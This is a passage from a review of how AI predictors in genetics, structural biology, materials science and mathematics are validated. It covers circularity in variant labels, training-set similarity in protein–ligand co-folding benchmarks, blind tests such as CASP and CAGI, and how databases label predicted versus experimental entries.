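Grimm and colleagues found the same problem when they compared 10 existing tools on five datasets. Circularity could make a tool appear to be the best, even ahead of methods that combined several tools. The clearest case was a version of FATHMM that weighted its scores by how often related proteins had recorded disease variants. It led on datasets where most proteins had either harmful or harmless variants, but not both. It lost that advantage on proteins that had both.

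Researchers still use this contrast as a test. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* describes a "pure" dataset, in which each protein has only pathogenic or only benign variants, and a "mixed" one, in which each protein has both. A predictor that does much better on the pure set has probably learned to recognise proteins.

Type 1 circularity is easier to prevent, at least in principle. REVEL was trained partly on variants that were in clinical databases by October 2015, so *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* also tested it on variants that ClinVar released after that date. But REVEL combines the scores of other predictors, so a tester has to consider their training data too. A cutoff date also doesn't prevent type 2 circularity, since most new variants are in genes already in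 the archive.

A test from the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a series of community challenges, shows how well the gene alone predicts whether a variant is pathogenic. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, collected 10,456 missense variants that two clinical databases had added or newly classified between November 2021 and April 2023. They excluded variants that already had a known classification, along with any in the same codon (the three DNA letters that specify one amino acid) as one of those variants. They then gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously classified variants that were pathogenic.

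This crude score had an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score based on evolutionary conservation did about as well, and AlphaMissense reached 0.88. Much of a seemingly good result can therefore come from information about the gene alone.

Rastogi and colleagues also built a balanced set of 2,140 variants from 504 genes, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene. Many predictors trained on clinical labels did worse on it, while AlphaMissense and others that hadn't used such labels did not. This supports type 2 circularity as the explanation. But balancing may overcorrect, because some genes tolerate changes better than others, and a good predictor should take that into account.

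### Labels that depend on predictions or frequency

Even a new variant in a new gene can have a label that isn't independent of the predictors. Under the clinical rules for classifying variants, a computer prediction counts as evidence, and the resulting classification may go into ClinVar. Researchers may later use that classification to test the same predictor.

Suppose 100 variants each have 5 points of other evidence, one short of "likely pathogenic", and a predictor adds a point to 80 of them. Those 80 enter ClinVar as likely pathogenic, and the other 20 remain uncertain. A later test that leaves out uncertain variants excludes the 20 the predictor didn't support, so the predictor appears to have found all the pathogenic ones, whether or not it was right about any of them.

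Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated some of their results. ClinGen's recommendations, which allowed some predictions to count as more than "supporting" evidence, came out in 2022, while the test variants were being classified. AlphaMissense wasn't available until September 2023, so its scores can't have influenced those labels directly. Its results may still be inflated, because its scores resemble those of older predictors that laboratories were using. In later ClinVar test sets, AlphaMissense's scores could influence the labels directly. Rastogi and colleagues want the databases to record which evidence supports each classification, so that testers can remove variants whose classifications depended on predictions.

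Population frequency can also make validation circular. Laboratories classify many variants as benign because they are too common to cause a rare disease. A predictor that uses frequency can therefore match those labels by applying the same rule. It will be less helpful for a patient with a rare disease, because the doctor has usually ruled out the common variants already.

Rastogi and colleagues measured this by comparing the pathogenic variants with benign variants of different frequencies. Three of the four leading predictors that used frequency did markedly worse when the benign variants were very rare. The version of BayesDel that uses frequency had an AUROC about 4% higher overall than the version without it, but did worse on the rarest benign variants.

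AlphaMissense doesn't take a variant's frequency as an input, but its training data labelled common variants as benign. The CAGI test excluded variants that already had clinical labels but kept those that were only listed in gnomAD, the population database. AlphaMissense could therefore have trained on some of the test's benign variants, labelled benign because they are common. The size of this effect is unknown.

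The clinical rules can also count the same population data twice. *Evaluating the use of paralogous protein domains to increase data availability* points out that gnomAD is the source both for measures of how well a gene or region tolerates change and for the separate evidence that a variant is rare. The Bayesian version of the guidelines multiplies likelihood ratios as if each piece of evidence were independent, so the calculated probability is too extreme when two pieces overlap.

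### Familiar pockets and unfamiliar ligands

Structural biologists usually try to prevent leakage by training a model on structures released before a cutoff date and testing it on later ones. The Protein Data Bank makes this easy because it records release dates, but a new entry isn't necessarily a new kind of structure. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, by Walters, includes a figure of eight structures from a popular test set that are nearly identical to structures deposited before the cutoff. The homodimer test set for the 2026 complexes release relied on a similar cutoff date.

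The effect is largest for co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the structures of a protein and a ligand (a small molecule that binds to it) together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to measure the effect. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix.

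For each system, the researchers looked for the most similar one in the training data. They scored similarity by multiplying how much the two ligands overlapped in volume and chemical features by the fraction of the binding pocket that the two proteins shared. An overlap of 0.8 and a shared fraction of 0.5 would give 0.4, or 40 on a scale of 100. They counted a prediction as successful if the predicted ligand was within 2 ångströms of its experimental position and the lDDT for distances between ligand and protein was above 0.8.

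Success fell steadily as similarity decreased for all four models. Two later papers give figures for AlphaFold 3 in the hardest range. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports a success rate of 61% on FoldBench, a general benchmark, but 29% on the least familiar systems in Runs N' Poses. Clinical Laboratory International gives 23.3% for systems with a similarity of 20 or less. The difference between 29% and 23.3% is small for samples of this size. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark without the most common kinds of ligand, has only 76 of its 2,073 systems in that range, so a measured rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

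Older filters miss much of this similarity. Developers often count a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein, and AlphaFold 3's makers counted a ligand as new if its chemical fingerprint was less than 85% similar to any in training. But distantly related proteins can have the same pocket, and ligands with different fingerprints can fit into that pocket in the same way. In the popular PoseBusters test set, 87% of complexes score above 50 for similarity to the training data, so a high average result on such a set mainly reflects performance on familiar cases.

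To check whether the unfamiliar systems were simply harder to predict, Škrinjar and colleagues used a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a given pocket by estimating physical forces. When they supplied the correct protein structure, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. They also copied the ligand's position from the most similar training system and adjusted it slightly. On familiar systems, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when success required only that the ligand be within 2 ångströms of its true position. Both results suggest that the models depend heavily on memorized arrangements.

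More training data hasn't removed the problem. Boltz-2 learned from structures up to June 2023, including more than 25,000 that Boltz-1 hadn't seen. More of the test systems therefore resembled its training data, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1. Jang and colleagues combined the internal representations of four models and raised ESMFold2's success rate on FoldBench from 64% to 68%. But on the systems least similar to the training data, the combination's success rate was 29%, the same as AlphaFold 3's.

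IsoDDE, a newer drug-design engine from Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company related to DeepMind, succeeded on 50% of the hardest systems, more than doubling AlphaFold 3's accuracy. So the low rates reflect the limits of particular models rather than of the approach in general. However, IsoDDE is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that developers of open tools can only guess how it works.

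Other experiments suggest that co-folding models can place a ligand without relying on the chemistry of its binding pocket. Walters describes a test in which Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced every amino acid within 3.5 ångströms of a ligand with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of what holds the ligand in place. AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its original position in all three proteins tested. Three proteins is a very small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the model relied on contacts between protein and ligand.

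Having the right answer in the training data may not help if other answers are more common. Eva Nittinger and colleagues chose 16 proteins with two known binding sites each, a main one and a secondary one. Most structures of these proteins have a ligand in the main site. The models often put ligands for the secondary site into the main one, although their training data probably included the correct structures.

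A user can't calculate the Runs N' Poses similarity for a new ligand, because that requires the ligand's experimental position. Confidence scores are only a partial substitute. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) examined seven models that had each made 25 predictions per system. For about three-quarters of the systems, the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong. For the rest, choosing the prediction with the highest ipTM confidence score succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random.

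Agreement among the 25 predictions was more informative. Broster and colleagues' CORE score measures it as 1 minus the average distance from each predicted position to its three nearest neighbours, with each distance capped at 2 ångströms and divided by 2. If the three distances were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 ångströms for every prediction, the score would be 0.8. CORE distinguished right from wrong top-ranked predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for ipTM. It needs no experimental structure, but it can't detect the error when a model gives the same wrong answer 25 times.

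### Splitting crystals by chemistry or date

In materials science, the simplest test sets aside a random share of a database. Crystal databases contain long series of near-copies, such as the same structure with manganese in place of iron, so a random split usually leaves a close relative of each test crystal in the training data. The databases are so repetitive that in 2023 Kangming Li and colleagues could remove up to 95% of the training data with little effect on accuracy on a randomly chosen test set.

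Leave-one-cluster-out validation, which Bryce Meredig and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a stricter test. A program groups materials by chemical similarity, trains a model on all but one group and tests it on the remaining group. This is closer to the problem of finding a new kind of material. However, the result depends on how the program forms the groups, and a very unusual group may be harder to predict than any material a chemist would ask about.

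Researchers can also split a database by date. In another 2023 paper, Li and colleagues tested a neural network trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project on compounds in the 2021 version. Its average error had been 22 meV per atom in a random test, but it was roughly 300 meV per atom for a group of alloys in the newer version. That is too large for judging stability, where differences of a few tens of meV matter. The error rose so much because the older version contained few comparable alloys, so it won't necessarily rise as much for other new crystals.

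A test split by date can also be too easy. Many crystals in newer databases come from replacing elements in older ones, as GNoME's did, so a model may have been trained on very similar crystals. The share of stable crystals in the test also affects the results, as it did for CHGNet's precision on ion-exchange candidates. Testers therefore have to report what kinds of crystal are in the test, how many are stable and when they entered the database.

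Leakage can affect laboratory trials too. One of the A-Lab's reported successes was in its training data, and the compound closest to MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ was in the reference set used to check for novelty.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In mathematics, leakage doesn't make a correct proof wrong, but the proof may not be new. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to problems the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

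Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, confirmed that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. The searches weren't evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems, but they were still useful because some of the papers were obscure or described the problem in different terms.

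Later claims went through more screening. Terence Tao and other mathematicians started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known predecessor from those for which someone later found an earlier proof. In a study from January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers used a Gemini-based system on 700 problems marked open, then had experts check the promising answers for correctness and novelty. They reported results on 13 problems. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had answers in the literature.

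This screening can turn up an earlier proof, but finding none doesn't prove that a result is new. The DeepMind researchers also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. An expert who doesn't know the original would have no reason to suspect this. AI has now solved problems far more famous than most of Erdős's, and an overlooked published proof is much less likely for those because many people have been looking for one.

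Organisers can avoid data leakage by testing models on unpublished results. For First Proof, a set of ten research problems that OpenAI attempted in February 2026, mathematicians chose results they had already proved but not published, and kept the proofs encrypted until after the deadline.

### Blind tests of protein structure

In a blind test, participants submit their predictions before the answers are public. Structural biologists have done this every two years since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Organisers look for proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine, and publish only their sequences. Research groups submit models by a deadline, and assessors compare them with the experimental structures as these become available. According to CASP (2026), the 17th round released its targets between May and August 2026 and received tens of thousands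 of models from over 100 research centres.

Nobody outside the experimental groups has the answers, so CASP results are convincing evidence of progress. Its organisers date the main advances to three rounds. In 2018 the best methods got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. In 2020, when AlphaFold 2 took part, many predictions were about as accurate as experimental structures. In 2022 predictions of protein complexes improved greatly. The organisers thought the 2024 results suggested a plateau in some important areas.

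*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 at least one predictor got the fold right for every single-protein target, and calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved. The remaining errors mostly involved shortened sequences, irregular regions, and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. All three also occur among the single-chain entries in the AlphaFold Database.

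The results of the 17th round came out at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, Mao and Yang (2026) say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, several rankings for complexes, and estimating the accuracy of models. The team also came first at predicting stoichiometry, which is how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Predicting this well would help users of the 2026 homodimer release, but a first place doesn't show how often the team was right.

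The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs on a supercomputer, adds evolutionary information and selects among the resulting structures. The AlphaFold Database contains the output of a much simpler procedure, repeated for hundreds of millions of proteins. CASP measures what the best groups can do with a limited number of targets, and their success rate will usually be higher than that of a bulk release.

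A blind test can also have targets that are easy because they resemble a model's training data. In 2024 CASP obtained unpublished protein–ligand structures from pharmaceutical companies, so no participant could have seen them. But Škrinjar and colleagues note that there were few targets and that the Protein Data Bank already contained very similar complexes. Methods that copied and combined known ligand positions often did as well as AlphaFold 3 on individual systems.

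### CAGI's missense challenge

CAGI applies a similar idea to genetic variants. For its sixth missense challenge, teams had to submit a score for every possible missense variant by October 2021. Nobody, including the organisers, knew which variants clinical databases would classify next. Rastogi and colleagues then waited for 18 months of new classifications, which gave them 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants. The assessors didn't know which team had made which predictions until they finished their analysis.

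The assessors compared 60 predictors, only 12 of which were submissions to the challenge. They added the other 48, including AlphaMissense, which was released after the test variants had been classified. They checked that none had been trained on the new clinical labels. For AlphaMissense, they also removed the variants its developers had used to decide when to stop training. The comparison was therefore strictly blind for the submissions, while for some of the other predictors it relied on a careful split by date.

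Two predictors that used population frequency, ClinPred and MetaRNN, had the highest AUROC, at 0.92. VARITY, which combines other predictors without using frequency directly, reached 0.88, the same as AlphaMissense. Several others were within a few hundredths. The ranking changed with the purpose. MISTIC, for example, was good at finding some pathogenic variants with few false alarms, but poor at finding nearly all of them.

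Missing predictions complicated the comparison. EVE gave no score for 37% of the variants. When Rastogi and colleagues kept only the variants that every predictor had scored, 23 of the 26 main predictors performed better. The excluded variants were evidently harder to predict than average, so a predictor can look better if it leaves them unscored.

The labels limit what the test can show. Every predictor did better on pathogenic variants from ClinVar than on those from the Human Gene Mutation Database, which collects claims from the research literature. The literature probably contains more mistaken claims, but ClinVar may also contain easier variants. To get more reliable labels, the assessors looked at the 47 ClinVar variants that several laboratories had classified without disagreement. Some predictors separated them perfectly, but this is weak evidence with so few variants.

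### Blind tests of crystal structure

Chemists who study organic crystals have run blind tests since 1999. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which maintains the main archive of organic crystal structures, obtains unpublished structures and gives participants the chemical diagram of each molecule. Participants then predict how the molecules pack together. This is difficult because one molecule can often form several crystals, called polymorphs, with nearly the same energy.

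The seventh test, whose results appeared in 2024, had seven target systems and two stages. In the first stage, groups generated possible structures. Many found the observed forms of a small, flexible agricultural chemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets, which included a drug candidate and a copper compound. Two groups correctly predicted that a crystal would be disordered, which nobody had done in an earlier blind test. In the second stage, 22 groups ranked the same sets of structures by stability, so their ranking methods could be judged separately from their ability to generate structures. Methods based on DFT generally agreed with experiment to within their expected errors.

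Inorganic crystal discovery doesn't seem to have an established blind test. Matbench Discovery is the closest in scale, but its answers are public and come from DFT calculations. The GNoME release can serve as a set of predictions fixed in advance, because chemists can compare it with any compound they make later, but such comparisons mostly reveal successes.

The University of Florida trial came closer to a blind test, because the predictions were public before the team started and the team reported its failures. But the researchers chose the targets themselves, and some of the compounds were already known.

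A proper blind test for inorganic crystals could follow the CCDC's model. Laboratories would hold back newly determined structures, and organisers would circulate only the chemical formulas. This would test whether a system can predict the structure and disorder of a compound that exists. Finding out how many predicted compounds chemists can make would still require trying to make a random sample of them.

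### Small samples and solvable targets

Blind tests are small because each answer takes months of laboratory work. Even if a method gets the fold right for all 60 targets in a test, its failure rate could still be nearly 5%, since a method that fails 5% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting all 60 right. In a database of 260 million predictions, a 5% failure rate would mean 13 million wrong folds.

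Blind tests can also include only targets whose answers someone could determine. CASP needs proteins that yield an experimental structure, which excludes most long disordered regions. CAGI can use only variants that laboratories have managed to classify, which excludes the uncertain ones that doctors most need help with. Success in either test is good evidence that a method works on similar cases, but a larger test with targets chosen in the same way would have the same gaps.

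Tests on old and new cases can also disagree because they measure different things. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tests on known ligands suggested that AlphaFold 2's protein models were worse than experimental structures for predicting how drugs bind. But when researchers used each to search for new ligands and tested the candidates in the laboratory, the models and the experimental structures led to similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. The models may have shown alternative shapes of the protein that suit other molecules. A chemist looking for a new drug would learn more from the search than from the test on known ligands.

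Even the experimental answer may be incomplete. In the seventh crystal test, DFT calculations consistently found the known forms of the drug candidate to be at least 4 kilojoules per mole less stable than the best predicted structure. The organisers concluded that there is probably a more stable form that nobody has made yet. They still had to score the prediction as a miss, and only further attempts to crystallise the compound can show whether it was right.

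## How reference databases separate predictions from experiments

Researchers usually test a predictor against known answers from a reference database. If the database also contains predictions, its users need to be able to tell them apart from experimental results. Otherwise a tester may score one model against another model's output, or a developer may train a new model on an old one's mistakes. Predictions can also complicate claims of novelty. Juelsholt notes that MatterGen's developers checked its crystals against two databases of calculations as well as the ICSD, so a crystal that existed only as a calculation counted as known. That is a reasonable way to measure how often a generator repeats old predictions, but it would be unfair to a chemist who was the first to make one of those crystals.

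### Proteins: separate archives, shared display

The Protein Data Bank used to accept structures computed without an experiment. Its managers moved these out of the main archive in July 2002, according to RCSB PDB's *Access to Legacy Theoretical Models*. In November 2005, experimentalists and modellers met at Rutgers University to decide what to do with such models in future. *Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules* (Berman, Burley and colleagues, 2006) reports that computed models already far outnumbered experimental structures, and that nobody agreed on the best way to assess their quality. The participants unanimously recommended that the archive accept only structures "substantially determined by experimental measurements". wwPDB's *2006 News* announced that the rule would apply from 15 October 2006.

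The word "substantially" allows for some computed content, because every experimental structure is partly a model. Researchers who use cryo-electron microscopy, for example, may fit a computed structure into a blurry map, and the workshop participants agreed that the archive should still accept the result. A related archive, PDB-IHM, accepts structures that combine several kinds of evidence, as long as some of that evidence is experimental.

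The wwPDB, the partnership that runs the archive, also requires depositors to supply their data. It has required the measurements behind X-ray structures since 2008 and the maps behind cryo-electron microscopy structures since 2016 (wwPDB, 2025). Other researchers can therefore check a structure against the evidence. They can't edit someone else's entry, but they can deposit their own interpretation of the same data once a peer-reviewed paper describes that interpretation.

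An archive that excludes predictions can still contain wrong structures. Nobody can withdraw a structure after its release, but if it turns out to be wrong, the depositor can correct the coordinates or the wwPDB can declare the entry obsolete, which leaves the file public. The US Office of Research Integrity found that one researcher had reported falsified or fabricated work involving 12 structures. The wwPDB declared five of them obsolete after journals retracted the papers, and the other seven after the office formally requested it in April 2018.

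Researchers can deposit purely computed structures in ModelArchive, but not in the AlphaFold Database. By the end of 2024, ModelArchive held 618,491 models, including 1,373 old ones from the Protein Data Bank (Tauriello, Waterhouse and colleagues, *ModelArchive*, 2025). Depositors must describe how they made a model and estimate its accuracy. Curators check that the record is complete and consistent, but they don't reject models for low confidence, so inclusion is not evidence that a model is accurate.

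Predicted and experimental structures use similar file formats, which makes them easy to compare but also easy to confuse. Experimental files have a column for B-factors, which show how spread out each atom's position is. By convention, modellers put confidence scores such as pLDDT in that column, according to ModelArchive's instructions. Because a high B-factor means an uncertain position and a high pLDDT means a confident one, a program that reads a predicted file as an experimental one would treat the most reliable parts of the protein as the least reliable.

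RCSB.org, the website of the Protein Data Bank's US centre, offers experimental structures alongside more than a million computed models, most of them from the AlphaFold Database. RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models and RCSB.org* explains how to tell them apart. Experimental structures have a dark blue flask icon, and computed models have a cyan computer icon. A computed model's identifier also shows its source, with AF for the AlphaFold Database and MA for ModelArchive, as in AF_AFB3EWR1F1. Searches leave out computed models unless the user turns on a switch.

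The way the site lists assemblies could still mislead people. An assembly is the complex a protein forms when it is working, and experimental entries often list one. The site lists each computed model as its own assembly so that searches for assemblies include it. A user could take this to mean that a protein with a single-chain model works alone, although the listing is not a prediction that it does.

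A website that copies predictions also has to keep up with corrections. In one update, RCSB PDB refreshed its 999,255 AlphaFold models. A fault had made 26,934 of them inaccurate, and AlphaFold's makers had since improved those. The faulty versions had low pLDDT scores, so a careful user would probably have avoided them, but anyone working from an old download would still have them.

The AlphaFold Database also separates the predicted complexes released in 2026 by confidence. Homodimers that passed the cutoffs have their own pages. Han and colleagues put the rest, with their interface scores, on a file server for people who analyse predictions in bulk or develop new methods. They wanted to reduce the risk that biologists would read too much into weak predictions.

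This should protect a biologist who looks up a single protein, but the biologist could mistake a missing page for evidence that the protein doesn't form a homodimer. About a third of the known homodimers in the test set missed the cutoff. The bulk files will also attract machine-learning developers, who may train new models on them. Developers can filter the files by score but aren't required to.

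### Crystals: a label copied from another database

The Materials Project calculates a structure even for compounds that chemists have known for a century, so it can't separate its entries in the same way. Instead, it labels each one as theoretical or experimentally observed. Its staff explained the method in a reply to KyuJung_Jun in the project's forum thread *How is the 'theoretical' tag determined?*. A program compares the crystal's structure, both before and after DFT adjusts the atoms, with the entries in the ICSD. If the crystal matches an experimental entry, it counts as observed. An "observed" label therefore means that someone has reported a similar structure, but the coordinates on the page are still calculated.

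When staff gave that explanation, the program couldn't match ICSD entries in which different elements share a site, though they planned to add that ability. An ordered version of a known disordered compound would therefore have looked like a material nobody had made. Several of the A-Lab's disputed discoveries involved the same confusion.

Ordinary compounds can be mislabeled too. In the forum thread *Errors of determining if materials are experimentally observed*, the user robinzyb pointed out that the site listed a well-known cubic form of gallium nitride as not observed, even though it had several matching ICSD entries. A staff member thought this was probably a bug.

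Juelsholt found a more serious error in entry mp-21512, for the compound Ta₂CrO₆. In March 2025 the Materials Project listed it as experimentally verified with the rutile structure. Experiments show that this structure distorts into a less symmetrical one when tantalum makes up more than 65% of the metal atoms. In Ta₂CrO₆ it makes up 66.7%, so the real compound should have the distorted structure. The same error occurs in the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre's database, to which the Materials Project links, but not in the ICSD.

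The composition is just past the boundary, so this is a less drastic mistake than listing a compound that doesn't exist. But a developer who trusted the label would train a model on the wrong structure as if it were confirmed. Juelsholt says nobody knows how common such errors are, and advises developers to check databases thoroughly before training on them.

The ICSD contains some predicted structures. In *Conflicts between theoretical tag and icsd_ids tag*, Peking_jo asked why some Materials Project entries had ICSD numbers but were still labelled theoretical. Staff replied that the ICSD labels its structures as theoretical or experimental, and that the Materials Project copies those labels. So an ICSD number alone is not proof that anyone has made a compound. FIZ Karlsruhe, which publishes the ICSD, selects and evaluates the theoretical structures it includes. Its editors also add remarks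 to entries to explain possible inconsistencies.

The Materials Project has added GNoME's crystals gradually. It withdrew its original set of 2,047 in late 2024 and started again with crystals calculated using r²SCAN, the more accurate functional. *Database Versions* lists 15,483 additions in December 2024, another batch later, and 74,052 in June 2026, for a total of about 117,000. Staff told Ballmer, in *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, that they had started with about 119,000 crystals that were stable according to r²SCAN calculations, and were working to add the rest of the 381,000. Crystals missing from the database haven't necessarily failed the r²SCAN test, since Merchant and colleagues applied it to only part of their list.

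Users must accept a non-commercial licence before they can see or download the GNoME entries. This makes it harder to download the entries without realising where they came from, though the licence isn't a quality label.

Errors in calculated data often affect many entries at once, and staff can correct them together. In 2023 the Materials Project temporarily deprecated every compound containing ytterbium, because a flaw in how the calculations treated that element had produced wrong energies. In February 2025 it added 1,073 recalculated ytterbium materials. A change of method can also alter results without new evidence about a compound. A 2021 update to the project's energy corrections changed many formation energies and made some compounds appear less stable. Anyone citing a crystal's stability should therefore include the database version.

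### Variants: predictions inside classifications

ClinVar contains classifications submitted by laboratories and other groups, but not the predictors' scores. Users get those from DeepMind's AlphaMissense catalogue or from collections of many predictors' scores, such as dbNSFP. ClinVar gives each classification up to four stars for how thoroughly people have reviewed it. A classification gets one star if it comes from one laboratory that states its criteria, two if two or more such laboratories agree, three if it comes from an expert panel, and four if it comes from a professional practice guideline.

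A predicted score can still affect a ClinVar entry through a laboratory's reasoning. Suppose two laboratories each have 5 points of evidence for the same variant, one short of "likely pathogenic". Each adds 1 point for the variant's AlphaMissense score and submits it to ClinVar as likely pathogenic. The entry gets two stars, although both laboratories would have called the variant uncertain without the score. The stars correctly show that the laboratories agreed, but a user could easily assume they reached their conclusions independently.

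Submitters' comments explaining their evidence are optional and written as free text, so a developer can't reliably remove every classification that depended on a prediction. Expert panels usually publish the evidence codes they applied, so their classifications are safer test data, but the panels have reviewed only a small share of variants.

Only the submitter can revise a classification. ClinVar can flag one that seems outdated or mistaken and exclude it from the overall result, but only one submission at a time. Any classifications that relied on the overly lenient default cutoffs of older predictors will therefore stay in ClinVar until somebody reviews them.

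### Mathematics: open, conjectured and proved

Mathematical databases separate conjectures, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved, from theorems. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems gives each problem a status such as open, proved or disproved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the website had 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom maintains the statuses, and visitors can suggest corrections in the comments. A problem can stay marked as open after somebody has solved it, as happened with the problems that OpenAI's researchers looked up in 2025.

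The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) mixes proved and unproved statements on the same page. An entry gives the first terms of a sequence, such as the prime numbers, followed by formulas and comments from contributors. Contributors should introduce an unproved formula with a word such as "Conjecture" or "Empirical". Volunteer editors review changes to entries. They also keep some incorrect sequences from the literature, mark them "dead" and link to the correct versions, so that someone who sees the wrong sequence in an old paper can find the right one.

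Google's Formal Conjectures collection states problems in the programming language Lean and tags them as open or solved. An open problem has a placeholder where its proof would go. Lean can confirm that a statement is meaningful, but not that it matches the question the mathematician asked. A small mistake, such as leaving out a condition, can turn a famous problem into an easy one. For a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, Epoch AI took 50 statements from this collection and had AI write the other 18. It warned that the statements might contain errors and looked for experts to review them.

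Lean's main library, mathlib, has the strictest rule. Contributors can add a theorem only with a complete proof that Lean accepts. They can define an unproved conjecture and prove what would follow from it, but the theorem must then include the conjecture as an assumption. In the other three fields, a user may be unable to tell that a result depends on a prediction.

### The rules compared

| Database | How it separates predictions or conjectures | Who can change an entry's status | What happens to an entry found wrong |
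|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Separate archive for experimental structures | Depositors and wwPDB staff | They correct it or declare it obsolete, and it stays public |
| AlphaFold Database | Separate archive for predictions | The database's team | The team replaces it in a new version |
| Materials Project | Label only | Staff, who copy the ICSD's labels | Staff recalculate or deprecate it |
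| ICSD | Label only | FIZ Karlsruhe's editors | Editors correct it or add a remark |
| ClinVar | Mixed: scores are elsewhere but can influence classifications | The submitter | The submitter revises it, or ClinVar flags it |
| Erdős problems site | Label only | Bloom | Bloom updates the status |
| OEIS | Label only, in the text | Volunteer editors | Editors correct it or mark it "dead" |
| Formal Conjectures | Label only | The project's maintainers | Maintainers correct the statement |
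| mathlib | Theorems need a complete proof | Maintainers, if Lean accepts the proof | Contributors correct any misleading definition |

Separate archives are safest for users who don't read documentation, because a file's source shows whether it contains a prediction or an experimental result. Labels work only if everyone who copies the data also copies the labels. The label marking a crystal as theoretical has to pass from the ICSD to the Materials Project and then into a developer's training set, and an error or omission at any stage can make a calculated structure look like an observed one.

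### Training on predictions

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model partly on its own earlier predictions, a method called self-distillation. DeepMind used it to improve the accuracy of AlphaFold 2. It first trained a version on experimental structures and used that version to predict structures for about 350,000 other protein sequences. It then kept the confident predictions and trained the system again from scratch, drawing about three-quarters of the examples from those predictions and the rest from the Protein Data Bank.

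The new model could learn from the first model's predictions, which contained no new measurements, partly because DeepMind made the task harder the second time. DeepMind gave the new model only part of each protein or fewer related sequences, but trained it to reproduce the structure that the first model had predicted with more information. The new model also trained on a much wider variety of proteins than the experimental archive contains.

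AlphaFold 3 initially tended to predict false compact structures for disordered regions, whereas the older system usually drew them as long, loose ribbons. DeepMind added the older system's predictions to the training data so that AlphaFold 3 would draw ribbons too. The ribbons aren't accurate structures either, but users can recognise them as a sign of disorder.

The AlphaFold Database has made this kind of training easier for other developers. Han and colleagues credit it with helping to improve Boltz-2, a structure predictor, and to develop Proteina, which designs new proteins. They also want developers to be able to train models on predicted complexes.

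The main safeguards are to keep experimental structures in the training data, filter the predictions by confidence, and test the finished model only against experiments. Filtering removes only the errors to which the first model gave low confidence. In the test of the 2026 homodimers, about one in seven accepted predictions was for a protein that stays single. A model trained on a set with that error rate could learn to predict pairs for such proteins. Its agreement with AlphaFold would then not count as independent support for the prediction.

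Self-distillation can also undermine a test based on dates. Suppose a developer trains a model on structures released before 2022 and on predictions from another model, which was trained on structures released up to 2024. Information from the later structures can reach the new model through those predictions. Testers therefore need to know the training cutoff of every model that contributed to the training data.

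GNoME's networks learned from DFT results instead of their own predictions, which corrected mistaken energies but couldn't restore the missing disorder. MatterGen's training data had the same weakness. Juelsholt found three versions of TaCrO₄ in it with the metals on separate sites, although all the experimental evidence suggests that they mix. He proposes, half in jest, that chemists develop calculations that handle disorder better before training more AI models on the results.

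In mathematics, developers can train a model on its own proofs with much less risk, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. But if a problem is translated badly into Lean, the model can learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement.

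## Mathematics: checking a construction and checking a conjecture

If somebody claims that an object with certain properties exists and supplies the object, a short program can often check the properties directly, without a long proof. The check depends only on the object, so it doesn't matter who or what produced it. A conjecture about every object of some kind is harder to check. One counterexample refutes it, but if there are infinitely many cases, no number of examples can confirm it.

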